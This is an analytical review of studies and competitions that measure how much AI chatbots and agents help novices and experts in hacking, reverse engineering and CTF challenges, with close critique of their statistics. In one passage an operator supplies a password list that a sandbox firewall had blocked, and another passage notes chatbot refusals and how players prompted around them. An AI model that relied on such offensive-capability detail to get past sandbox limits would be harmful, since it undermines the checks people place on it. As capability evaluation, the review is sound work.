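Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would reduce the gain to less than 20 per cent. The 0.06 is most likely a mislabelled average. The same passage gives average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices in sessions without AI, but these match the averages over all sessions, with and without it. Averaging 0.04 and 0.07 also gives roughly 0.06. If so, the 98 per cent gain stands, but the paper's check that its experts were better than its novices included sessions in which both had AI.

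The researchers found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, who averaged about 0.08 points per minute. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally good, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 24 people in each group. The measure also combines speed with understanding. Someone who earns 4 of the 8 points in 40 minutes scores 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns all 8 in 100 minutes scores 0.08, even though only the second person has fully explained how to get the flag.

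Experts showed no significant change overall, because AI sped up parts of their work and slowed down others. Experts with AI were more than twice as fast on four functions that contained well-known algorithms, but several times slower on two functions with code written specially for the challenge. EURECOM says on its website that experts often put the time they saved into the unfamiliar code. That could be a sensible choice, but it didn't significantly improve their rate of understanding.

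AI also misled three participants. Each reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, that a model had suggested but that did not exist. They spent at least 231 per cent longer than average on the functions involved. The paper reports misunderstandings of any kind in 20 of the 96 explanations, and half of those came from people working without AI. It therefore doesn't support the claim on EURECOM's page that AI misled people in this way in about 20 per cent of sessions.

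People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more also tended to score lower. The feature may have misled them, or they may have turned to it when they were already stuck. The study also advises analysts to ask all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. Participants who did this averaged 0.13 points per minute, compared with 0.08 for everyone with AI. But good analysts may need fewer return visits anyway, so telling a weaker analyst to ask early may not help much.

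With AI, experts produced an average of 84 names, comments and other labels for the code, up from 54 without it, and novices produced 67, up from 41. Labels people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but those written by a model were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the function does. A manager who judges testers by the volume of their notes could therefore be misled, because AI can increase the volume without increasing what the tester knows.

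Reverse engineering is only a small part of most pentests. Participants knew which program to study and weren't allowed to run it or use a debugger, so they couldn't test a suspected flaw by triggering it. A pentester usually can, so some false leads should take less time to rule out. The study also didn't test whether AI helps people choose a target, gain privileges or move to other machines.

### Meta's earlier study of hackers

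Neither of these studies gave AI to professional hackers doing their usual work. An older study at Meta came closer. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 employees, half of whom were experts in offensive security and half of whom had technical jobs outside security. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine with ordinary web search, then an hour attacking a different one of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, as a chatbot.

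The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges. Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model than without it and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with it and saved less than 2 minutes on each. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, and no novice completed all the phases in either hour.

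The 22 per cent increase sounds larger than it is because it is relative. A novice who would complete one phase without AI would complete an average of 1.22 with it. The model seems to have been better at explaining than at hacking. Novices said it reduced mental effort and felt they learned faster with it. One expert found it useful for weighing up next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits, and another said it was "as bad as I am" at these challenges.

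Everyone worked without AI first, which weakens the comparison. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour to the second, making the AI look better than it was. But some may have been short of time because the session ran into their meetings, which would have the opposite effect. Others waited for the model to finish long answers to give the observers a complete record. One published reply, about printers, took 37 seconds, and a few dozen like it would use up a large share of an hour-long test.

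The model used in the study is now mainly of historical interest. The result for the experts is still relevant, because they were offensive security specialists and got no measurable benefit from a chatbot. It is unknown whether similar specialists would benefit from the models available at the end of 2026.

### Does AI narrow the gap between novices and experts?

All three studies found larger gains among the less skilled, as the table shows. Researchers call this skill-levelling.

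| Study | Models | Measure | Change for less skilled | Change for more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 405B | Phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Basque and colleagues | GPT-4o and others of its time | Points of understanding per minute | +98% | Small and not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Completion of the easiest attack chain | +18 points | +5 points |

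This agreement is modest evidence for skill-levelling. If each study were equally likely to favour either group, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three favoured the less skilled. "More skilled" also means different things in the three rows. It meant professional hackers at Meta and technical people below expert level in RAND's trial.

Each study on its own is weaker evidence than the table suggests. To show that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, researchers have to compare their gains, and the difference between those gains is more uncertain than either gain alone. In RAND's trial, novices gained 18 points and experts gained 5, a difference of 13. With 40 people in each of the four groups and completion rates near one half, the margin of error on that difference would be about plus or minus 31 points. RAND would have needed about 460 people in each group,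 or more than 1,800 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points.

The reverse-engineering study has a similar problem. Its novices improved significantly and its experts did not, but that alone doesn't show that the novices improved more. The experts may also have improved, but by too little for the study to detect, and the true difference between the two groups' gains may be small.

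Novices can also gain more percentage points because they start from a lower base. Suppose AI doubles everyone's odds of completing a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices who succeed 50 per cent of the time without AI would rise to 67 per cent, and experts who succeed 90 per cent of the time would rise to 95. These gains of 17 and 5 points are close to RAND's 18 and 5, even though AI improved both groups' odds equally. On a harder task, where novices start at 10 per cent and experts at 50, the same doubling would give experts the larger gain, 17 points compared with 8.

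Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts may depend as much on the difficulty of the task as on the people. Experts have little room to improve on easy tasks. On very hard ones, novices may fall far behind, or both groups may fail, as they did on RAND's harder chains. A pentest includes both easy and very hard tasks, so a firm could find that AI brings its junior staff closer to its seniors at scanning but leaves them further behind at exploiting unusual flaws.

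Who gains most from AI may also depend on whether you measure solve rate or speed. In the RAND trial, novices had the larger time saving. By contrast, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that at NeuroGrid, the Hack The Box competition of November 2025, the best teams gained most in speed and weaker teams gained most in solve rate.

Evidence from programming suggests that AI may even slow experts down. EURECOM's page compares its results with a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The reverse engineers did not slow down overall, but in both cases experts spent time checking and undoing what the AI produced. A novice may skip that work because they don't know anything is wrong.

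In pentesting, someone has to vouch for the findings. A novice who gets the right answer with AI has matched an expert on the test, but may be unable to tell a client why the flaw matters or notice when the AI is wrong. One expert in the reverse-engineering study worried that novices might get through many programs without understanding them. A firm can check whether junior testers understand a finding by asking them to explain and reproduce it without AI.

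### Testers with agents

The people in these three studies had chatbots or AI features built into an ordinary tool. By late 2026, testers could use agents that run the attack themselves, but there is much less evidence on how those help people.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one undergraduate, who co-wrote the paper, as she learned to hack with CAI, the agent framework from Alias Robotics. The project lasted nearly a year. She had about six years' experience with computer systems but had never entered a CTF or carried out a pentest. After practising with CAI on beginner challenges, she tried five from Austria's national cybersecurity competition, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and solved four.

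Schachner and Wachter compared her with 29 people who had tried the same challenges earlier and answered a survey. She solved a text-message puzzle in an hour, while the respondents took 2.3 hours on average. But she needed 7 hours for a challenge that took them 1.8 hours on average, partly because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She didn't solve a cryptography challenge despite making 20 attempts over 10 hours.

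This comparison can't show how much CAI helped her. Nobody knows what she would have solved without it, given the same months of practice and her six years of computing experience. Most of the 29 were not beginners, so their results can't show how she would have done unaided. They also don't represent people working without AI, since only 31 per cent said they had no experience of using AI in their work. They volunteered for the survey, so people who did well may have been more willing to answer, and they reported their times from memory. For two of the five challenges, the solve rate is based on only four respondents.

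The study also didn't test CAI alone, so it can't show what she added to the agent. Schachner and Wachter chose not to run statistical tests on a single case.

The case study is more useful for showing how a beginner experiences an agent. Before the project, the student found CTFs intimidating and didn't know where to start. She reported that CAI laid out possible approaches and broke problems into smaller steps. Afterwards, she said, she could do beginner-level tasks on her own but might need help with advanced techniques. This fits RAND's finding that AI helps novices most at the start, although it is one person's account of her own learning. She also noticed that she relied on the agent more when she was stuck, and worried that following its suggestions uncritically would limit what she learned.

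As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to hack with or without an AI agent. That month, AISI had agents attack a well-defended simulated company network, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

The closest controlled evidence comes from programming. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied 59 computer science students who used either coding agents or chatbots. Students with agents were productive but understood their code less well, and then found it harder to extend. The agents also masked differences in the students' background skill, so their abilities seemed more equal until they had to build on their own work. The same might happen to a pentester who lets an agent break into one machine and must then work out how to reach the next. But programming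 students are very different from professional testers, and a tester may be able to use the agent to reach the next machine too.

Another study from outside hacking shows how such a trial could work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people try to reproduce the results of published research code, either by hand or with an agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Everyone uses the same software environment and hardware. Those working by hand may search the web but not use generative AI, and they add a term to each Google search to suppress its AI-written summaries. Software records the agent sessions, and every participant completes a questionnaire after each run. A hacking trial with similar records could measure how often testers stepped in as well as whether they succeeded.

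Its organisers would need new challenges, though. RAND's harder attack chains were too difficult to reveal an uplift in 2025, because almost everybody failed them. People with 2026 agents would show a very large uplift on the same chains, but the agents can solve them with little guidance, so a skilled tester would have almost nothing to add.

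## Hacking competitions between teams with and without agents

The trials described so far had at most 157 participants. Competitions attract thousands of players, but the players usually decide for themselves whether to use AI, which makes the results harder to interpret. Probably the largest such comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a competition Hack The Box held in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges, at four levels of difficulty, in nine fields such as cryptography, forensics and web security. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 had agents and 958 did not. The agents connected to the competition through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other software, and Hack The Box says they worked under human oversight.

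### What the scoreboard showed

According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 73.3 per cent of active teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of human-only teams. The report also gives the first figure as 87 out of 120 teams, which is 72.5 per cent, so one of those numbers is slightly wrong. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with agents solved an average of 27 per cent of the challenges (about ten), and those without solved 16 per cent (about six). Hack The Box's press release attributes the 16 per cent to "top human-only teams", which is hard to believe because the winner of that division solved all 36 challenges.

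Hack The Box also compared the two divisions at different ranks.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, as a multiple of the rate without | Speed with agents, as a multiple of the speed without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best team with agents solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human-only team solved them all. Three challenges defeated every team with agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the developer whose agent came fifth, reports that two involved attacking compiled programs and one involved a blockchain. Hack The Box had rated one of them only medium in difficulty. Together, the 120 teams with agents therefore solved just one more challenge than the best of them did alone, so adding more such teams would probably have achieved little. These agents dated from late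 2025, and 0ca's used models including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex.

### Where the figure of 3.2 comes from

The average team with agents didn't solve 3.2 times as many challenges as the average team without. Hack The Box calculated a separate ratio for each challenge and then averaged the 36 ratios. Let *a* be the share of agent teams that solved a challenge, *h* the share of human-only teams that solved it, and *n* the number of challenges. Then:

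Mean of ratios = (a₁/h₁ + a₂/h₂ + … + aₙ/hₙ) / n

Ratio of averages = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Suppose a competition has two challenges. The easy one is solved by 60 per cent of agent teams and 40 per cent of human-only teams, a ratio of 1.5. The hard one is solved by 10 per cent and 2 per cent, a ratio of 5. The mean of these ratios is 3.25. But the average solve rates are 35 per cent and 21 per cent, so agent teams solve only 1.67 times as many challenges as human-only teams on average. The mean of ratios gives the hard challenge as much weight as the easy one, even though few teams solve it.

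Hack The Box says it chose this method to stop the most popular challenges from dominating the result. The method is reasonable for measuring the advantage on a typical challenge, but it also favours whichever group is in the numerator. If agent teams are twice as likely to solve one challenge and human-only teams are twice as likely to solve another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25 in favour of agent teams. Dividing the human-only rate by the agent rate instead would give a mean of 1.25 in favour of human-only teams.

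On the easiest challenges, agent teams had a solve rate of 42.6 per cent and human-only teams 19.1 per cent, a ratio of 2.23, while Hack The Box reports an advantage of 2.40. For all active teams, counting those that solved nothing as zeros gives an estimated average of 0.725 × 27, or about 20 per cent, for agent teams and 0.46 × 16, or about 7 per cent, for human-only teams. The ratio of these averages is roughly 2.7, and it falls to 1.7 without the teams that solved nothing. The figures all favour the teams with agents, but the 3.2 figure does not mean that a team with agents can be expected to solve 3.2 times as many challenges.

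Hack The Box reports that the advantage of agents peaked at a ratio of 3.89 on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 on hard ones, and concludes that agents hit a ceiling. The drop may also be a result of averaging. 0ca's lists include eight hard challenges, two of which no agent team solved. If Hack The Box counted those two as ratios of zero, the average for the other six was about 4, so the agents' advantage may not have shrunk on the hard challenges they could solve.

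The advantage also varied by field, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Hack The Box says that elite human teams were close to parity in coding and reverse engineering, but the ratios it gives for those fields are 2.09 and 2.17. If those ratios cover only elite teams, agents had a larger lead in both fields than the elite average of 1.69, and if they cover all teams, they don't show how elite teams did.

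### Who chose to use agents

Teams chose their own division in NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box calls a "controlled comparison". If stronger hackers were more likely to bring agents, the agent division would have scored higher even if the agents had not helped. Suppose experienced teams solve 20 per cent of the challenges and beginners solve 2 per cent, with or without an agent. If half of the human-only teams and nine in ten of the agent teams are experienced, the human-only division averages 11 per cent and the agent division averages 18.2 per cent, which is 1.65 times as high.

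Agent teams needed some technical preparation to connect their software to the competition, and 0ca adapted an existing hacking agent to do it. The human-only division didn't require this, so it may have attracted more people who tried one challenge and left. More than half of its active teams solved nothing. Excluding those teams from the comparison removes casual visitors, but it also removes serious players whom an agent might have helped. So 1.7 isn't necessarily closer to the true effect than 2.7.

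Selection could also have had the opposite effect. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, interviewed a challenge designer who said that senior players had told organisers they would not compete unless AI was banned. If players like these preferred NeuroGrid's human-only division, the competition's results would understate how much agents help. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger without knowing how good the teams were before the event.

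The teams also differed in size and budget. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes entering the human-only division alone and finishing in the top four. In the agent division, 0ca began with a free model to save money and tried GPT-5.1 Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges, two of them hard. Macaulay and colleagues cite a report that one team spent about $8,000 on AI at a European competition in October 2025. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) argues that competition leaderboards increasingly measure how much AI a team can afford. His employer, the security firm OtterSec, is paying for experiments with new competition formats.

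### Elite teams and speed

The results for elite teams are fragile because they include so few teams with agents. The top 5 per cent is six of the 120 teams with agents and about 48 of the 958 human-only teams. On a challenge that half of the elite human-only teams solved, one more success among the six agent teams would raise the ratio of the two groups' solve rates by about 0.33. Comparing equal percentiles also assumes that the two divisions started with the same mix of skill. If the agent division had a smaller share of beginners, its top 5 per cent was a more select group.

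The falling ratio resembles the skill-levelling found in the controlled studies, but some of the fall is unavoidable, because once human-only teams solve half of the challenges, agents can at most double the score. The gain in percentage points may even be larger among the top teams. Across all active teams, it was about 12 points (from 7 to 20 per cent, with the difference calculated before rounding). If the top human-only teams solved half of the challenges, a hypothetical but plausible figure, a team with 1.69 times their score would solve about 85 per cent, a gain of 35 points.

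Hack The Box measured speed by the median solve time on each challenge, counting only the teams that solved it, and found that agent teams were 43 per cent faster overall. Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower "on average". These could both be true if Help Net Security means the arithmetic mean. For example, if five agent teams solved a challenge in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 hours, and five human-only teams took 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the agent teams would have a lower median (3 hours against 5) but a higher mean (8 hours against 5). Hack The Box does say that weaker agent teams were 12.5 per cent slower and often got stuck in loops.

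As in RAND's trial, counting only those who finished can also hide an advantage. On challenges in the second-easiest group, about 20 per cent of agent teams and 6 per cent of human-only teams succeeded, so the agent times probably include more of the weaker teams. It is also unclear from the method note whether timing began when the competition opened or when a team started the challenge. 0ca spread the challenges over six machines at the start. If timing began when the competition opened, an agent working on many challenges at once would look fast on all of them, even if it worked on each one no faster than a person.

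In a blog post for security managers, Hack The Box describes the speed advantage as "up to 4.1x more output". At the same elite level, teams with agents had 1.69 times the solve rate of teams without them. A faster team may finish early and then get stuck on the remaining challenges, so it could produce four times as much only if it had enough further work it could do.

### Agents with operators, or agents alone?

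People who took part in or studied NeuroGrid disagree about how much humans were involved in its agent division. Hack The Box's chief executive calls its entrants "human-in-the-loop AI teams", although the company's press release says only that they "often" worked this way. 0ca calls the event "AI-only", and Tang and colleagues call it "AI-first". The rule that agents connect through MCP doesn't show which description is right, because Hack The Box has described people using the same connection for copilots.

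0ca's account suggests that a single team could fit both labels. The developer reports solving nothing by hand, but encouraged agents to try new approaches when they gave up, which is an intervention. The agent software had solved 18 challenges before a stage headed "Human-in-the-Loop", in which 0ca solved five by working interactively with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a code editor.

The winning team's account is also mixed. A paper by Mayoral-Vilches, whose company built the winning agent, presents the agent's 41 out of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one) as a triumph of autonomous hacking. But the paper also describes humans "teleoperating" the agent in competitions.

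The agent division therefore included both teams that helped their agents and teams that mostly left them alone, in unknown proportions. There was no separate division for unaided agents, so the agent division's average does not measure what either human-AI teams or agents alone can do.

### Project Nightfall

Hack The Box also runs a yearly competition for companies' security teams. In 2026 it was called Project Nightfall, and people and agents could play on the same team. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 agent accounts in 54 teams, though only 46 of the accounts were active. Agents made up 2.7 per cent of registered accounts and earned 4.6 per cent of the points. Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68 per cent) had an agent account, compared with 16 (about 21 per cent) of the teams ranked 26th to 100th.

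Hack The Box acknowledges that this association doesn't prove agents caused the better results. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. A company that pays for a large, well-trained team may also pay for agents, and a larger team is more likely to include someone who wants to set one up. Since half of the agent accounts were inactive, some of the 17 leading teams may not have used theirs.

The 4.6 per cent also doesn't measure AI's contribution. A player who got the answer from a chatbot and submitted it from a personal account would count as human, and an agent that followed its operator's plan would get full credit for the flag. The share of points could also be small overall but large for a few teams. A better test would take teams that entered in both 2025 and 2026 and compare changes in rank between those that added an agent and similar teams that didn't.

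Teams got faster over the competition's three years. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved everything rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. But the challenges and the entrants changed each year, and most of the gain in speed came before 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports the Nightfall figures in August 2026, but its headline refers to NeuroGrid's 36 to 32 result from nine months earlier.

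### Other competitions

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three ways of working with AI on the same 16 challenges at CSAW, a student security event, in 2025. The 17 teams that guided a language model by hand solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two teams whose agents ran alone averaged 5.5, and the three teams that combined agents with human help averaged 7.7. The first average may be too low, because the paper's counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves, or 3.2 per team, which would still be the lowest of the three averages.

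The combined teams look best, but there were only three of them. The published averages and ranges imply that they solved 5, 9 and 9 challenges, while the two autonomous teams solved 5 and 6. If those five scores were shuffled at random among the teams, the combined teams would do at least this well 3 times in 10. Teams also chose their own method, and those able to build an agent may have been better hackers to begin with. No team worked without AI, so the results can't show whether adding AI improves on humans working alone.

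Other 2026 events show how strong teams with AI have become, but not how much the people contributed. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at Insomni'hack used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The three it missed were a challenge of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a task that required persuading the organisers in person. Macaulay and colleagues also mention that a human-only division at another event drew little interest because it offered no reward. Organisers who want a useful comparison group may therefore have to offer equal prizes.

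The top 50 teams in Carnegie Mellon University's 2026 picoCTF all solved every challenge. Kearns, Jones and colleagues report in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) that the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7 per cent in earlier years to over 18 per cent. They think AI is the most likely cause, but they didn't observe which teams used it. Because the top 50 teams tied on a perfect score, their scores also can't show whether a person improved on an agent.

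Some organisers now ban human intervention during the competition. Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon* did so and ranked teams by how much their agents solved. AI Village's *HalCTF*, announced for the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, also requires agents to capture flags on their own. Such contests could measure the operator's contribution if they let a randomly chosen half of the teams intervene.

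## Does the team beat the agent working alone?

NeuroGrid's scoreboard couldn't show how much the operators added to their agents. A February 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, at IBM Research and the American university William & Mary, came closer to measuring this. While students competed in a 24-hour CTF, the researchers ran agents on the same 17 challenges without human help. The best agent scored enough for second place. Its developers then helped it with the challenges it had failed, and the combined score would have come first. But this second test was small, and its design favoured the human-AI team.

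### Students with a chat assistant

Of the 95 people in the competition, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. They could use CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built, which offered three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5) and recorded every conversation.

Before the event, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and about 60 per cent expected to refine ideas with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this". Most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but participants sent back a command's output a median of 23 seconds after the assistant suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggested commands.

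Players may have been less careless than they appear in the logs. A player who ignored a bad command left no record of rejecting it, and the 23-second figure covers only commands whose output somebody sent back. But the person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the conversations and similarly concluded that players had become an interface between the AI and the computer. A player in that role rarely corrects the model's mistakes or spoils its good steps, so the pair should do about as well as the model would with the same tools, but more slowly.

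Players with more experience of AI got more from the assistant. They succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27 per cent for those with little experience. The best players told the model what they suspected and what they had already seen. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to delay its replies on purpose. Inexperienced players gave less context and received 91 per cent of the refusals, including one for simply requesting a target's social security number.

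Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of hacking skill, but they measured AI skill by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. Anyone who has solved more than ten has also practised hacking. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that 64 per cent of players with low hacking skill and high AI skill achieved middling or high scores. Of the 41 participants, it counts 22 with low hacking skill and 22 with low AI skill, including three skilled hackers. That means 19 people were low in both skills and three were low in hacking skill but high in AI skill, and 64 per cent of three is not a whole number.

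Teams generally handed over larger tasks as the day went on, but higher-scoring teams moved toward smaller ones. They gave the assistant whole challenges at the start, which may have been a quick way to collect the easy points, then broke the harder challenges into smaller tasks and did more of the thinking themselves. Weaker teams asked specific questions early and later fell back on requests such as "What should I try next?".

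Some of the weakest players pasted in the same challenge again and again in the hope of a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. It is unclear how often this worked, because they say it succeeded only 13 per cent of the time, but an appendix defines that figure as the share of repeats that coincided with a failure. One complete beginner instead asked the assistant to explain things and used the answers in later requests. That player solved several challenges and came second among those with no experience.

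### The same models without the students

The researchers compared four agent programs, each with the same three Claude models, for 12 configurations. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Two were academic systems designed for CTFs, Cybench and the NYU agent. The fourth was a proprietary agent from one of the top teams at NeuroGrid. Its developers ran it themselves and said they had told it only to "solve the challenge".

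Each configuration had up to three attempts at each challenge. With Sonnet 4.5, the limits on model fees were $3 for the first attempt, $5 for the second and $10 for the third.

| Agent | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 7 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
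| Cybench | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the student teams. Its model fees were about $95. If it spent the full $18 on each of the five challenges it failed, the 12 it solved cost about $5 in total.

Tang and colleagues say the agent ran for about four hours. But the average times in their results add up to nearly 15 hours over the 17 challenges, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out most of the time spent on failures. Even 15 hours is less than the 24 the students had.

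The table also shows that agents running the same model solved anywhere from 3 to 12 challenges, so the result for "the agent alone" depends heavily on which agent is tested. The two weaker agents restricted the model to a fixed set of tools or to special commands it may not have known well, while the two stronger ones let it install what it needed and type ordinary commands. A team that solved eight challenges would have beaten the NYU agent by one and lost to the proprietary agent by four, so a study that compares a team with a weak agent can easily find a gain from teamwork.

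The chat assistant offered the same models as the agents, so a better model can't explain why the best agents outscored most students. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the students' prompts and the context they left out. Another explanation is the chat window, since students had to relay each command and its result, while an agent could try its next idea immediately. If the rules had let a student start Claude Code and leave it running, that student could have scored 4,600 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence against pairing people with a chatbot than against human-AI teams in general. The scoreboard also included players from outside the study, so it doesn't show what people can do with or without AI.

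In a parallel from biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several 2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, but the models alone often did better still. Many of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, which give a novice less chance to contribute than a hacking challenge does.

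### Where people and agents differed

Pairing a person with an agent can help most when the person can solve problems the agent can't. Tang and colleagues believe that people and agents have complementary strengths, and cite reverse engineering as a field where people have the advantage. The solve rates below, calculated from their results, only modestly support this view.

| Category | Average student team | Average of the 12 configurations | Best agent |
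|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Forensics | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Web | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Other | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |
| All challenges | 25% | 33% | 12 of 17 |

The paper reports some much larger gaps because it adds up the differences for all the challenges in a category instead of averaging them. For example, it has agents leading by 56 percentage points in the "other" category, but that is the total for five challenges, and the average lead is 11 points. For forensics, the lead is about 10 points in the text and about 45 in the table, and the average is again 11.

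The human advantage in reverse engineering is tiny. Twelve agent configurations attempted three challenges each and solved 6 of a possible 36. At the students' solve rate, they would have solved about 7. The agents' average also includes configurations with weak models, whereas the best agent solved two of the three challenges.

Individual challenges give better evidence that people and agents find different things difficult. About 63 per cent of student teams solved the cryptography challenge that students found easiest of the three, but two-thirds of the agent configurations failed to solve it. A weak agent might have gained from working with a typical student team.

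The best agent had much less to gain. None of the other configurations solved any of the five challenges it failed. Of the 43 student teams (a number implied by the percentages), one solved the reverse-engineering challenge the agent failed, one solved another of the five, and none solved the remaining three. Pooling the solutions of the best agent and all 43 teams would have given 14 solved challenges, two more than the agent solved alone.

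Counting flags may miss some of what people contributed, because flags give no credit for partial progress. In the hardest challenge the author reviewed, players had to recover hidden data from the firmware of an unknown device. One student team using the chat assistant solved the whole first part, getting further than Claude Code, the NYU agent or Cybench. On an easier programming challenge, the same team pasted in the instructions without adding anything and did no better than the agents. This comparison covers only one team on two challenges, but it suggests that the benefit of adding a person depends on whether they supply knowledge the model lacks.

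### Pair hacking

After the unaided runs, Tang and colleagues asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time by "pair hacking". A person watched the agent's progress and could give it a hint, install software or carry out a step for it. The pair solved two more challenges, worth 300 and 500 points, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700.

One of them was the reverse-engineering challenge, a program that opened a window and revealed the flag when the user entered the right password. The agent's sandbox had no display, so the program wouldn't start. Working alone, the agent had spent the rest of its budget trying to make it run.

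The developers' operator, who had reverse-engineering experience, intervened three times. The operator first told the agent to stop trying to run the program and read its code instead. When a firewall blocked the agent from downloading rockyou.txt, a well-known list of leaked passwords, the operator supplied the file. The operator then checked the agent's decryption logic and prompted it to search the code more widely. The agent discovered that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random-number function, and it recovered the flag by doing so.

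These interventions required different amounts of skill. Anyone could have put the password list in the sandbox beforehand. A simple rule, such as "try another approach after five failed launches", might have got the agent out of its loop. The last prompt is the most likely to have required an expert, because the operator had to know that the decryption logic was sound and the problem lay elsewhere.

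The missing password list may have mattered a good deal. On what appears to be the same challenge, Claude Code and the NYU agent found the password's hash, a scrambled version of it, but couldn't recover the password. A graphical interface also kept agents from the TinyPilot flaw in the university network study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). A person can help an agent past such a barrier, but a developer can also do this by giving the agent a display.

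The developers' help also couldn't lower the score, because they went back only to challenges that the agent had already failed. An operator who steers an agent from the beginning may interrupt an approach that would have worked. If such interruptions had made this agent fail one easy and one medium challenge out of the 12 it solved alone, the whole gain would have disappeared. CTF players can avoid this risk by letting the agent finish and then helping it only with the flags it hasn't found, but pentesters can't, because they have no list of the flaws that the agent missed.

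Five challenges are too few to show how often an operator can rescue a failed run. Two successes out of five is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 per cent. The developers also knew their agent far better than most testers would know a product they had bought, so they probably recognised its problems sooner.

The pair had extra time as well, on top of the agent's three attempts, and the paper gives neither the hours nor the cost. Nobody gave the agent the same extra time without help, so it might have solved some of the challenges by itself. A rough calculation shows how likely that is. Let *p* be the chance that one more unaided attempt solves a given challenge, and let *q* be the chance that at least one of three more attempts does. If the attempts are independent, then:

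*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

Chance of solving at least two of the five = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ − 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴

The agent had already failed up to 15 times, with three attempts at each of the five challenges. It would fail 15 times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time if *p* were 20 per cent, but about 46 per cent of the time if *p* were 5 per cent, so the lower value is more believable. At 5 per cent, three more attempts at each challenge would give the agent about a 15 per cent chance of solving two or more. Luck is therefore a possible but not very likely explanation for the pair's result.

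But this calculation assumes that the sandbox stays the same. If the display were missing, every attempt to run the program would fail, and adding a display might let the agent succeed on its next attempt. The most useful control would have given the agent a display, the password list and the same extra time, but no operator. If the agent had still failed, much more of the credit would belong to the operator's judgement.

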